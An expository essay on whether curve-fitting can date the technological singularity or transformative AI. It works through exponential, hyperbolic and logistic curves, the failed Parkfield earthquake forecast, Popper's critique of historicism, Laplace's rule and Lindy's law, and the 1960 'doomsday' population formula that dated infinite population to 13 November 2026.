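# Can a formula date the singularity? Trend extrapolation and its limits in forecasting transformative AI

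## What would be forecast, and with which curves

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it to predict future values. Demographers apply it to populations and chip makers to transistor counts. Some forecasters have applied it to the technological singularity, a proposed period when change, usually driven by AI that improves AI, would be too fast for earlier experience to guide prediction. Others forecast transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level, usually given as a probability distribution over years.

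In September 2026, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger an "intelligence explosion", as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from the AI governance institute GovAI, roughly defines the term as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Whether anyone can date an intelligence explosion by extending a curve depends first on which event the date is meant to mark.

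### What the word "singularity" covers

In the narrow mathematical sense, a singularity is a point at which a function stops having a finite value, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. If the formula for a growing quantity has (T − t) in its denominator, it gives infinity when the time t reaches T, so T is the blow-up date. A 1960 fit to world population produced the best-known example, 13 November 2026. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls this the very strict sense of the word, with speed and intelligence going to infinity. He adds that the laws of physics, or just a finite supply of energy, would stop the process short.

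Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* collects nine meanings of "singularity" from the literature and notes that few people, if any, find one of them, "infinite progress", plausible. He doesn't conclude that formulas predicting it are useless. A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date can describe present and near-future growth accurately, then stop applying near that date because something the model omits takes over. On this reading, the date is the latest point by which growth must have departed from the formula, which doesn't specify what happens instead.

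The statistician I. J. Good described a different event in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Strictly speaking, the argument requires only that AI at some point surpass people at designing AI. It does not depend on a curve or on anything becoming infinite. Chalmers treats Good's event as the core sense of "singularity", whether or not the machines also get faster or anything diverges.

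The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge emphasized what observers can know. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This claim concerns what follows the event and does not make its arrival unpredictable. Vinge himself dated the arrival, largely from the steady improvement of computer hardware.

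People often run these ideas together, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), explained why they contradict each other in their strong forms. One school holds that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so a forecaster can date future inventions with fair precision. But anyone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099 contradicts both Vinge, who held that nobody can predict beyond that arrival, and Good, who held that progress would then outrun the old trend. Good also conceded that he could not predict the machines that ultraintelligent machines would design: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" A trend can therefore at most date the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Sandberg's list even includes a usage in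 which the singularity is the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, rather than the moment when it becomes infinite.

### A date that can turn out wrong

OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told a podcast in July 2026 that "we're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). He saw no single moment that marked the tipping point, and he had already written in June 2025 that humanity was past the "event horizon" (The Indian Express, *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in May that humanity was only at the foot of the singularity, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed such talk as invention (Știrile ProTV, *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*). It's hard to think of an observation that would settle their disagreement.

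The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies, writes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that as far as he knows, none of the executives has defined the term. He tries several definitions, including growth beyond human control, people merging with computers, and Good's machine, and thinks the world meets none of them. He also lists ten tasks, taken from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, that AI at the level of the best humans should be able to do. By his count, AI could do at most two when he wrote. Models have improved since, and readers may dispute his count, but the list is more useful than the definitions because such disputes can be resolved.

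A forecast also needs a fixed date before anyone can check it. Vinge knew the jibe that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising success within thirty years. A forecast like that can be renewed every year and never fail, so he gave dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. That period has not yet ended. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, as quoted on organism.earth, and that deadline has passed. The date in Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast, which Chalmers lists as a singularity by 2021, has also passed, and Yudkowsky later disowned the forecast.

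Anyone can score a forecast that states a measured quantity, a level, a date and a probability. One common rule squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If AI fails to reach the level by the date, a forecaster who gave 60% gets a penalty of 0.36, and one who gave 90% gets 0.81. Infinity and "a new reality" can't be scored this way, so the forecaster has to replace them with a finite threshold. The thresholds closest to Good's event tend to be the hardest to verify. A score on a programming test is easy to check, but it may have little to do with whether AI can design better AI.

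### The exponential, the hyperbola and the sigmoid

Suppose a quantity is 1 today and reaches 2 in four years. Very different curves pass through those two points, or so close to them that no measurement would show the difference.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. If a quantity doubles every four years, the formula is x(t) = 2^(t/4), where t is the number of years from now.

| Years from now | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
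|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

The value passes 1,000 after about 40 years and a million after about 80. It eventually exceeds any number, but it is finite on every date. An exponential therefore has no blow-up date or other special moment, so someone must choose a threshold before the curve can be used to date it.

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the time left before a fixed date. The hyperbola through the same two points is x(t) = 8/(8 − t).

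| Years from now | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.75 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | infinite |

Here the doublings take 4 years, then 2, then 1, then half a year, and so on without end. Together they take only 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + ... = 8 years, because each doubling uses up half of the time that remains. After the first, 4 years are left, after the second 2, and after the third 1. The running total approaches 8 years but never passes it, so an unlimited number of doublings fits before that date.

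The same calculation works for other rates of shrinkage. If the first doubling takes d years and each later one takes a fixed fraction q of the one before, the total is d/(1 − q). With a first doubling of 4 years, the total is 8 years if q is one half and 40 years if q is 0.9, which makes each doubling 10% shorter than the last. Doubling times can also shrink too slowly to give a finite total. If they are 4, 2, 4/3, 1, 4/5 years and so on, their sum grows without limit, so growth can be superexponential (faster than every exponential) and still have no blow-up date.

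Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, which Chalmers quotes, gives a reason to expect doubling times to shrink. If computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are AIs running on the computers, then after the first doubling they think twice as fast and do the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ..., adds up to four years.

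Sandberg discusses one equation that covers both curves, X′ = gX^φ. X is the level of knowledge or technology, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a constant, and φ (phi) sets how strongly the current level affects that speed. At φ = 1, speed is proportional to level and growth is exponential. At φ = 2, doubling the level quadruples the speed, so the next doubling takes half as long. This is the hyperbola in the table. For any φ above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes four years, that date is 8 years away for φ = 2, about 60 years for φ = 1.1 and about 580 years for φ = 1.01. An ordinary data set would not be enough to distinguish growth at φ = 1.01 from an exponential.

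Some economists exclude φ above 1 on principle, because it implies infinite knowledge in finite time, which is impossible. Sandberg replies that nobody should require a simplified model to hold for all time. That seems right, but if the hyperbola may fail near its end, its divergence there is weak evidence about what will happen at that date.

The sigmoid, or logistic curve, starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. One example, with a ceiling of 100 and an early doubling time of four years, is x(t) = 100/(1 + 100 × 2^(−t/4)).

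| Years from now | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.99 | 1.96 | 3.85 | 7.41 | 13.8 | 24.2 | 39.0 | 56.1 | 91.1 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 1,024 |
| Sigmoid lower by | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 14% | 24% | 39% | 56% | 91% |

Growth on this curve is proportional both to the level already reached and to the room left under the ceiling. Early on, the room left shrinks too little, relative to its size, to slow growth much. The curve reaches its inflection point at half the ceiling, here after about 27 years, where it stops steepening and begins to flatten.

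When the exponential reaches 10, a tenth of the ceiling, the sigmoid is at 9.1, about 9% lower. A forecaster would see an even smaller gap, because they have to estimate the early doubling time from the same data, and fitting it removes most of the difference. An exponential with a doubling time of 4.15 years and a slightly adjusted starting value stays within about 1% of the sigmoid over the whole stretch. Measurement errors of a few per cent are then enough to hide the ceiling, so the forecaster can't tell whether growth will stop at 100, stop at 1,000 or continue without limit.

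Forecasters have to estimate the ceiling from something other than the early curve. Physics sets a very distant one. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light can reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, so exponential growth in anything that consumes resources must eventually slow. He finds a limit on knowledge less obvious, and neither point tells forecasters the year in which growth will slow.

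### Four choices behind a date

To turn measurements into a date, a forecaster chooses a quantity, a curve, the stretch of data to fit, and the threshold that counts as the event. Each choice can move the date. In a crude example, the quantity is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that AI systems complete with only high-level supervision, and the event is that share reaching 100%. According to GovAI, Anthropic put the share at 26% in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

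A straight line through the two points rises five percentage points a month and reaches 100% in November 2027. An exponential doubles roughly every month, reaches 100% in October 2026 and then continues past it, which is impossible for a share. A sigmoid with its ceiling at 100% never reaches it, so the forecaster has to choose a lower threshold. A threshold of 90% gives a date around New Year 2027, and 99% gives April. These dates are exercises in arithmetic and nobody should bet on them, because two points are not enough to choose between the curves.

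More points would help, but the forecaster would then have to choose which stretch of the data to fit. For the sigmoid in the table above, an exponential fitted to the first twelve years gives a doubling time of about 4.1 years, while one fitted to years 20 to 28 gives about 6.6, and both are correct readings of the data. No length is neutral, because a long stretch averages over changes in the pace of growth and a short one is more exposed to noise.

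The choice of which quantity to extrapolate can matter more than how well the curve is fitted. Vinge and the young Yudkowsky extrapolated hardware. Chalmers objected in 2010 that a hardware curve was a poor guide, however well it held, because the main obstacle to human-level AI was software, and no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. The Anthropic figure is nearer to the event that Good described, but it is one company's account of its own work, and it is hard to say what value would mark that event. At 100% on this measure, people would still be supervising. Good's argument begins when machines design better machines than people can, and a company might reach that point well before or well after full automation.

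## Events that recur and events that happen once

If an event has happened many times, a forecaster can study the gaps between past cases, look for the mechanism that produces them, and test a method on old cases before using it on the next one. If the method fails, the forecaster can test a better one on later cases. Nobody can do this for an intelligence explosion, because there has never been one.

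Solar eclipses are among the most predictable natural events. Astronomers know the laws governing the motions of the Earth and the Moon and can measure where both are now, so they can calculate the time of an eclipse to within seconds, decades ahead. They don't need to extrapolate from the dates of past eclipses, which serve instead to check the theory. An error in the theory would show up at the next eclipse.

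### The Parkfield earthquake forecast

Earthquakes also recur, but much less regularly. Parkfield, a small town in central California, sits on the San Andreas fault, and earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The gaps are 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, averaging about 22. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) used this record to forecast the next earthquake.

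Bakun and Lindh had a mechanism as well as a list of dates. In their model, steady plate movement loads the fault at 2.8 cm a year, and each earthquake releases about 60 cm of slip, so reloading takes a little over 21 years. The 1934 earthquake came about a decade too early to fit this interval. They suggested that a foreshock had set it off before the fault reached its breaking point. Their model therefore allowed an occasional early earthquake but ruled out late ones, since a fault that has reached its breaking point must fail.

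To get a date, they numbered the earthquakes from 1 to 6, set aside number 5 (1934) and fitted a straight line to the rest. The line is year = 1836.2 + 21.7 × number, which puts number 7 in 1988. The 95% confidence interval extended 5.2 years either side, and they concluded that the earthquake should come before 1993. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993), this was the first earthquake prediction that the US national evaluation council approved. The US Geological Survey (USGS), where both men worked, calls it unusual for its precision and high degree of confidence.

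The year 1988 "came and went with no earthquake" (LibreTexts, *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)*), and 1993 also passed without one. The earthquake came in September 2004, 38 years after the previous one. By then, the modelled fault would have stored more than a metre of slip. Under the squared-error rule, a 95% forecast that fails receives a penalty of 0.90 out of a possible 1.

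Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, had criticized the forecast well before 2004. He objected that it left out the 1934 earthquake because that earthquake did not fit the regular pattern of the others. He also thought the interval should have been one-sided, since everyone knew in 1985 that the earthquake had not come early. A one-sided interval put the 95% limit in October 1991.

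With the 1934 earthquake included, the same regression on all six dates gives 1983, two years before the article appeared, with a margin of about 17 years either side. Leaving out that one poorly fitting date had cut the stated uncertainty by about two thirds. The wider interval ends around 2000, so it would also have missed, though by much less.

Parkfield is a warning against trusting a series because it looks regular. The forecasters had a physical mechanism and repeated earthquakes of similar size on the same stretch of fault, but five gaps between earthquakes were still too few to show whether the fault ruptured at regular intervals. Because the forecast stated a place, a size and a deadline, seismologists could tell it was wrong, and they now have a seventh case to work with.

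A first-ever event has no series of past occurrences to extend. Forecasters of transformative AI have plenty of data on computing power, spending and test scores, but none of it records an intelligence explosion. At Parkfield the data points were earthquakes, so extending the line gave the date of an earthquake directly. With AI, a forecaster has to assume both that the curve will continue and that the event will happen when the curve reaches some level. Past measurements can lend some support to the first assumption, but very little to the second.

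### Popper's case against prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper thought the success of eclipse forecasts had misled people about history. He attacked historicism, his term for the doctrine that the social sciences should foretell the course of history, and took Marxism as his main example. His lecture *Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences* distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will follow") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* explains that he thought science typically makes conditional predictions. Astronomers can date an eclipse only because they also know that the conditions for their prediction hold. The solar system's motions repeat, and empty space isolates it from outside interference. Popper concluded that long-term prophecy works only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary,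 and recurrent", and that modern society is not one of them.

Parkfield fits this diagnosis fairly well. Bakun and Lindh noted that a magnitude 6.7 quake had struck Coalinga, 40 km away, in 1983, and that nobody knew how it would affect the timing of the next Parkfield earthquake. AI development is far less isolated than a fault, since it depends on investors, chip factories, electricity supply and governments.

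Still, isolation is a matter of degree. The weather is neither isolated nor stationary, yet tomorrow's forecast is useful. In his argument against long-term prophecy, Popper doesn't specify how many years count as long. Novack's Marxist reply, *Understanding History*, disputes Popper's view that history consists largely of singular cases. Popper himself granted that new religions and tyrannies arise in partly repetitive ways. But Novack's reply helps with forecasting an unprecedented event only if the forecaster can say which earlier events it resembles, and people disagree about that.

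Popper's best-known objection, from *The Poverty of Historicism*, is that trends are not laws, which hold wherever their conditions are met. A trend describes one stretch of history and can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes Popper's example of the trend Marx described towards accumulation of the means of production, which Popper would hardly expect to persist in a rapidly shrinking population. Popper also wrote that watching a single caterpillar, however carefully, won't help anyone predict its transformation into a butterfly.

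Critics replied that he had attacked a version of historicism that was easy to refute. *Historical Laws*, a review of the book, calls his construction of historicism selective, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports an argument by Hudelson (1980) that Marx never confused trends with laws. Even if Marx didn't, others can make that mistake. In *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017), Perone accused admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil of treating exponential trends as laws of development. Perone said he was disputing only the claim that the predictions had scientific status, not the predictions themselves.

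An extrapolation can avoid Popper's objection by claiming less, for example by predicting that AI will reach a stated level by 2030 if spending on AI chips keeps growing at its present rate and each doubling of computing power keeps adding as much capability as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Popper as holding that not even conditional predictions can rest on trends. In the passage in Farnam Street, he takes a milder view, accepting that "explained trends do exist" and last as long as certain conditions do. He recommends trying to imagine conditions under which a trend would disappear, which a forecaster does by listing those conditions in advance.

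People want a date with no conditions attached. To give one, the forecaster has to predict that the conditions will hold, which may be as hard as predicting the event. A forecaster who names the conditions only after a miss can also excuse any failed forecast, so they need to be recorded beforehand, along with the quantity and the deadline.

Popper believed another of his arguments refuted historicism on strictly logical grounds. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from Popper's 1957 preface: the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history. As Mises Wire points out, this would count against any view that claims to predict history, not just Marx's. It seems to apply especially strongly to AI,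 where the event being forecast is itself an advance in knowledge.

Popper's argument depends on its middle step, which is true in one sense, since anyone who could write out a future discovery today would already have made it. But a forecaster may need to know only the rate at which discoveries arrive, not their content. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, cites a study by the research group AI Impacts, which found that a notable unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Someone with a list of 170 such conjectures can expect roughly one to be solved next year without knowing any of the proofs. Popper's argument is much stronger when the forecast depends on one particular discovery, because an average rate is then a poor guide to the date, and there may be no comparable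 discoveries to average over.

Popper also worried that a prediction can influence the event it predicts. He called this the "Oedipus effect", because the oracle in the myth helps to bring about what it foretells, as Philosophy by the Way (2019) recounts from his autobiography. Predicting an eclipse does not affect it, and the Parkfield earthquake forecast brought instruments and scientists to the town but could not affect the fault. A forecast of transformative AI, however, might attract investment and bring the event forward, or it might alarm governments and companies into delaying it. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that Popper never overcame the inconsistencies that the effect created in his work.

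In principle, a forecaster can allow for people's reaction to the forecast. Suppose an event would have a 60% chance if nobody published a forecast, and every ten points of published probability reduce the real chance by three points. Publishing 60% would then lower the chance to 42%, but publishing 46% would lower it to about 46%, so that forecast would be accurate. To make this adjustment, the forecaster must know how strongly people will react, and for a first-ever event there are no earlier reactions to measure. A warning that people heed will also look like a failed forecast afterwards, even if it was accurate when published.

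### Laplace's rule and AI research since 1956

An event that has never happened still has a record of not happening. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating probabilities from such records. He imagined someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the past N days, and put the chance that it rises tomorrow at (N + 1)/(N + 2). The formula follows from treating every possible value of the daily chance as equally likely at the start. It gives the same result as adding one day with a sunrise and one day without to the record, then taking the fraction of days on which the sun rose.

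Davidson applies the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research began as a field in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The rule gives a chance of 65/66 that the next year will also pass without AGI. The chance of sixteen such years in a row is 65/66 × 66/67 × ... × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The rule therefore gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

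Davidson doesn't believe this figure, because the same rule, applied in 1956, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. Few ambitious research projects have odds like that. The early figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. If an attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance within ten years falls to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%.

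Davidson replaces the 50% with a lower starting chance, which he calls the first-trial probability. If this is 1/N and Laplace's other settings are unchanged, the chance of success in the next m years after n years of failure is m/(n + m + N − 1). Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, which gives 16/81. Davidson's central choice, N = 300, gives 16/379, or 4.2%. Choosing 1/300 instead of 1/2 has the same effect as adding 298 years of failure to the record.

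Davidson bases the starting chance of 1/300 on reference classes, which are sets of past cases to compare with the new one. Each class suggests a different starting chance, which the formula turns into a probability of AGI by 2036.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 at the least, 1/300 conservatively, 1/50 optimistically | 0.5%, 4%, 12% | Most informative |
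| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Below 9%, perhaps below 4% | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% | Least informative |

The mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. Davidson considers the top row the most relevant, but that row alone spans 0.5% to 12%. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

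The starting date also matters if it is moved back far enough. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since about 5000 BC. If the count starts then, a starting chance of 1/300 gives only 0.2% by 2036. Davidson replies that technology advanced far less in an ancient year than in a modern one. When he gives the early years less weight for this reason, the figure returns to about 3%.

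Davidson also tries counting researchers' work or computing power instead of calendar years. His central estimate rises to 8% with researchers' work and 15% with computing power, because both inputs were growing quickly and many more "attempts" would fit into the period before 2036. The computing version gives 28% if the starting chance is high and the count begins in 2000. His overall estimate, a mixture he weighted by intuition, is about 8%, with a range of 1% to 18% for other choices he finds plausible.

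Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the model as a sequence of separate attempts, each of which either produces AGI or doesn't. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy called the approach useless, objecting that a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson had argued that the attempts needn't be real, since the model can be treated simply as a way of spreading belief over the total effort AGI might require. That seems a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't solve the problem of choosing a starting probability.

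A larger limitation is that the method ignores almost everything people know about AI. If AGI doesn't exist at the end of 2026, Laplace's rule will give a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, and Davidson's version with 1/300 will give 2.6%. Both figures have fallen since 2020 only because six years have passed, and they would have fallen by the same amount whether AI had improved enormously or not at all. Davidson lists this among the framework's weaknesses and intends his result as a starting point to adjust with other evidence.

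### Lindy's law and the geyser

The same arithmetic can make continued progress look likely. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander responds to people who dismiss AI forecasts by saying that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid. He accepts this but asks why the bend should come now. He thinks the best way to predict a bend is to understand the process behind the trend. For someone who doesn't claim to understand it, he proposes Lindy's law as the default: a process will, on average, continue for about as long as it has continued already.

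He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, and puts the chance that it ends within another two years at 22%. He assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's duration. If the trend ends within two years, it will have lasted less than nine years in total, so at least 7/9 of it must already be over. The chance that a random moment falls in the last 2/9 of the trend is 2/9, or 22%. In general, a trend that has lasted n years has an m/(n + m) chance of ending in the next m years. This is Davidson's formula with N = 1, so Lindy's law and Laplace's rule are very nearly the same.

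The 22% depends on the choice of distribution and starting year. It comes from a Pareto distribution whose median is seven more years and whose mean is infinite. If "on average" refers to the mean, a different Pareto distribution is needed, and the chance of an end within two years becomes 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. Under the original distribution, dating the trend from 2017 gives 18%, and dating it from a change of pace two years ago gives 50%. Alexander himself says he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution means for AI. An "end" here is any change of shape, so the 22% includes the chance that progress speeds up.

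To make the law intuitive, he describes a person who walks past a geyser and reads on a sign that it last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have had to arrive at the very end of a very long cycle. If the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely, and the formula gives a probability of 60/70, or 86%.

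This is persuasive in large part because geysers erupt repeatedly. A visitor can arrive at an arbitrary point in a cycle that repeats whether or not anyone is watching, and a sceptic could test the rule by visiting a thousand geysers and keeping a tally. The AI trend will happen only once, and people are looking at it now because it has recently become dramatic, not because they came upon it at random. A comment on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* adds that if the number of people interested in the date of AGI grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them will be asking during the last doubling. Someone who reasons as a random member of that crowd, rather than as a visitor at a random moment, should expect AGI much sooner.

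The geyser therefore illustrates the rule without showing that it holds for a single trend. A large collection of other trends with measured lifetimes could support it, if AI resembles them closely enough. Without that evidence, Lindy's law is a reasonable reply to an unsupported claim that the trend is about to bend, but it is much less reassuring to someone who needs the trend to last, because it implies an even chance of a bend by 2033.

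The forecast also depends on which record the forecaster extends. AI research has gone 70 years without producing AGI, so Laplace's rule gives a chance below 3% of AGI in the next two years. AI capability has risen for seven years, so Lindy's law gives a 78% chance that the trend continues for two more. If two more years on trend would be enough for AGI, these numbers can't both be right, and elapsed time gives no reason to prefer either record.

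Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, suggested a related rule of thumb in June 2026, that a trend should be extrapolated about as far forward as its data reach back. By Lindy's law, a trend has an even chance of lasting that much longer. But the rule limits only how far to extrapolate, and the choice of curve can matter more. The exponential and the hyperbola tabulated earlier both rise from 1 to 2 in four years. After another four years, the most the rule allows, the exponential reaches 4 and the hyperbola reaches infinity.

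## The 1960 formula that dated infinite population to 13 November 2026

Kokotajlo's rule would have allowed the best-known date taken from a hyperbola. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to almost 2,000 years of world population estimates and extended it by only 69 years. The curve went to infinity in November 2026, and they put Friday the 13th of that month in their title. Interia's *Data końca świata 2026* (2026), published that day, gave the world's population as about 8.3 billion.

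### From cooperation to an equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population follows an S-shaped curve. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and his two co-authors thought people might be an exception because they communicate. People can form coalitions, and a population whose members are linked strongly enough behaves almost like a single player in a game against nature. A bigger population would then be better at feeding and protecting itself, so its growth rate would rise with its size.

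The paper calls the growth rate "productivity", meaning births minus deaths per person per year, and writes it as a. The growth equation is N′ = aN, where N is the population and N′ is the number of people added per year. If a were constant, growth would be exponential. The authors instead let it depend on population, a = a₀N^(1/k), and left the data to determine a₀ and k. The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

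where t₀ is the blow-up date, which they called "doomsday". They had proposed only a weak dependence on population, which would mean a large k. The fit gave a k of almost exactly 1, so that doubling the population doubles the growth rate. In Sandberg's equation this is φ = 2, the simple hyperbola.

For data, they collected 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to copy one another. An endnote adds that the calculations left out the year 1958. The method of least squares gave these constants:

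| Constant | Fitted value | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Blow-up date t₀ | 2026.87 | ± 5.50 years |
| K | 179 billion | ± 14 billion |
| k | 0.990 | ± 0.009 |

The formula is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until 13 November 2026. For late 1926, a century before that date, it gives about 1.9 billion people. The population's doubling time is always about half the time left. The paper prints this fraction as 0.445, but its formula gives 0.50. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

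Von Foerster and colleagues defended the date by calculating how closely earlier rulers could have predicted it. Using the evidence available at the time, Charlemagne would have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Von Foerster's team had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation, so they expected to be right within about ten years.

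That 4% is a share of calendar time. On a hyperbola, doublings are a better measure of how far a forecast reaches, because the population has to complete each one for the formula to hold. The formula's population doubles about five times between year 0 and 1958, from 95 million to 2.7 billion, and then infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

The early data were also weaker than a 7% error suggests. The formula closely fit the guesses of early population available in 1960, but Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the population of 2,000 years ago at about 300 million, three times the formula's figure.

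### How much of the date was a joke

The year came from the fit, but the exact day didn't. To two decimal places, 2026.87 covers about four days in mid-November 2026, including von Foerster's birthday on the 13th. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke, and TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) also says the authors picked it for the birthday. With a margin of five and a half years either side, they could have moved the date by several months without noticeably worsening the fit.

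*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) points out that they didn't expect an infinite number of people either. They also ran the formula backwards for fun, which put a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The paper's subtitle says that population will approach infinity on 13 November 2026 if it keeps growing as it has for two millennia. This is a conditional prediction of the kind Popper approved of, and the authors wanted people to keep the condition from being met. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. Without it, they wrote, our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

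Others cited the forecast with little regard for its condition. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) describes a chemical industry witness who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 that the coming population explosion made pesticides necessary. Textbooks in genetics, ecology and demography usually took the equation at face value.

### Ahead of schedule until the 1990s

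The table compares the formula's prediction with the real population at the start of each year, in billions. The last column is the yearly growth rate the formula requires at that moment.

| Year | Formula | Real population | Growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |
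| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | infinite |

In 1975 the world's population was over a tenth larger than the formula predicted, although the formula supposedly exaggerated growth. The formula's figure overtook the actual population only around 1994. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, also finds that the population was above the formula's prediction that year, about halfway between 1960 and the predicted doomsday.

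Growth rates had started to fall long before then. According to Mediafax's *Sfârșitul lumii, calculat pentru vineri, 13 noiembrie 2026* (2026), population grew by more than 2% a year in the 1960s and by less than 1% by 2020. The formula required only about 1.5% to 1.8% in the 1960s, so the actual population was pulling ahead of it. By 1990 the population was growing much more slowly than the formula required, but because of this earlier lead it was still about 5% above the formula's figure.

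Anyone who checked only the totals would therefore have missed the change for about 25 years. A plot of the growth rate against population could have shown it in the 1970s, when percentage growth no longer rose with population.

The population totals gave little warning in 1975, when von Hoerner recalculated the date. *Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018) recounts that he used a population of 3.7 billion growing by 74 million, or 2%, a year. He estimated that 54 years were left from 1972, which again gave 2026.

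Later writers disagree by decades about when the formula failed. *A Compact Mathematical Model* dates the divergence from the 1960s, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says it became evident in the late 1970s. SciTechDaily puts the loss of accuracy around 1993. The dates differ partly because the sources measure different things, and growth rates departed from the formula long before population totals did.

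As late as 2010, *Hominid evolution* reported no clear deviation from the hyperbola. It used a later blow-up date than the 1960 paper, whose formula gave 10.9 billion people for 2010, when the actual population was about 7 billion. Johansen and Sornette had likewise moved the date to 2052, give or take ten years. Refitting is legitimate when new data come in, but repeated refitting can postpone the date indefinitely.

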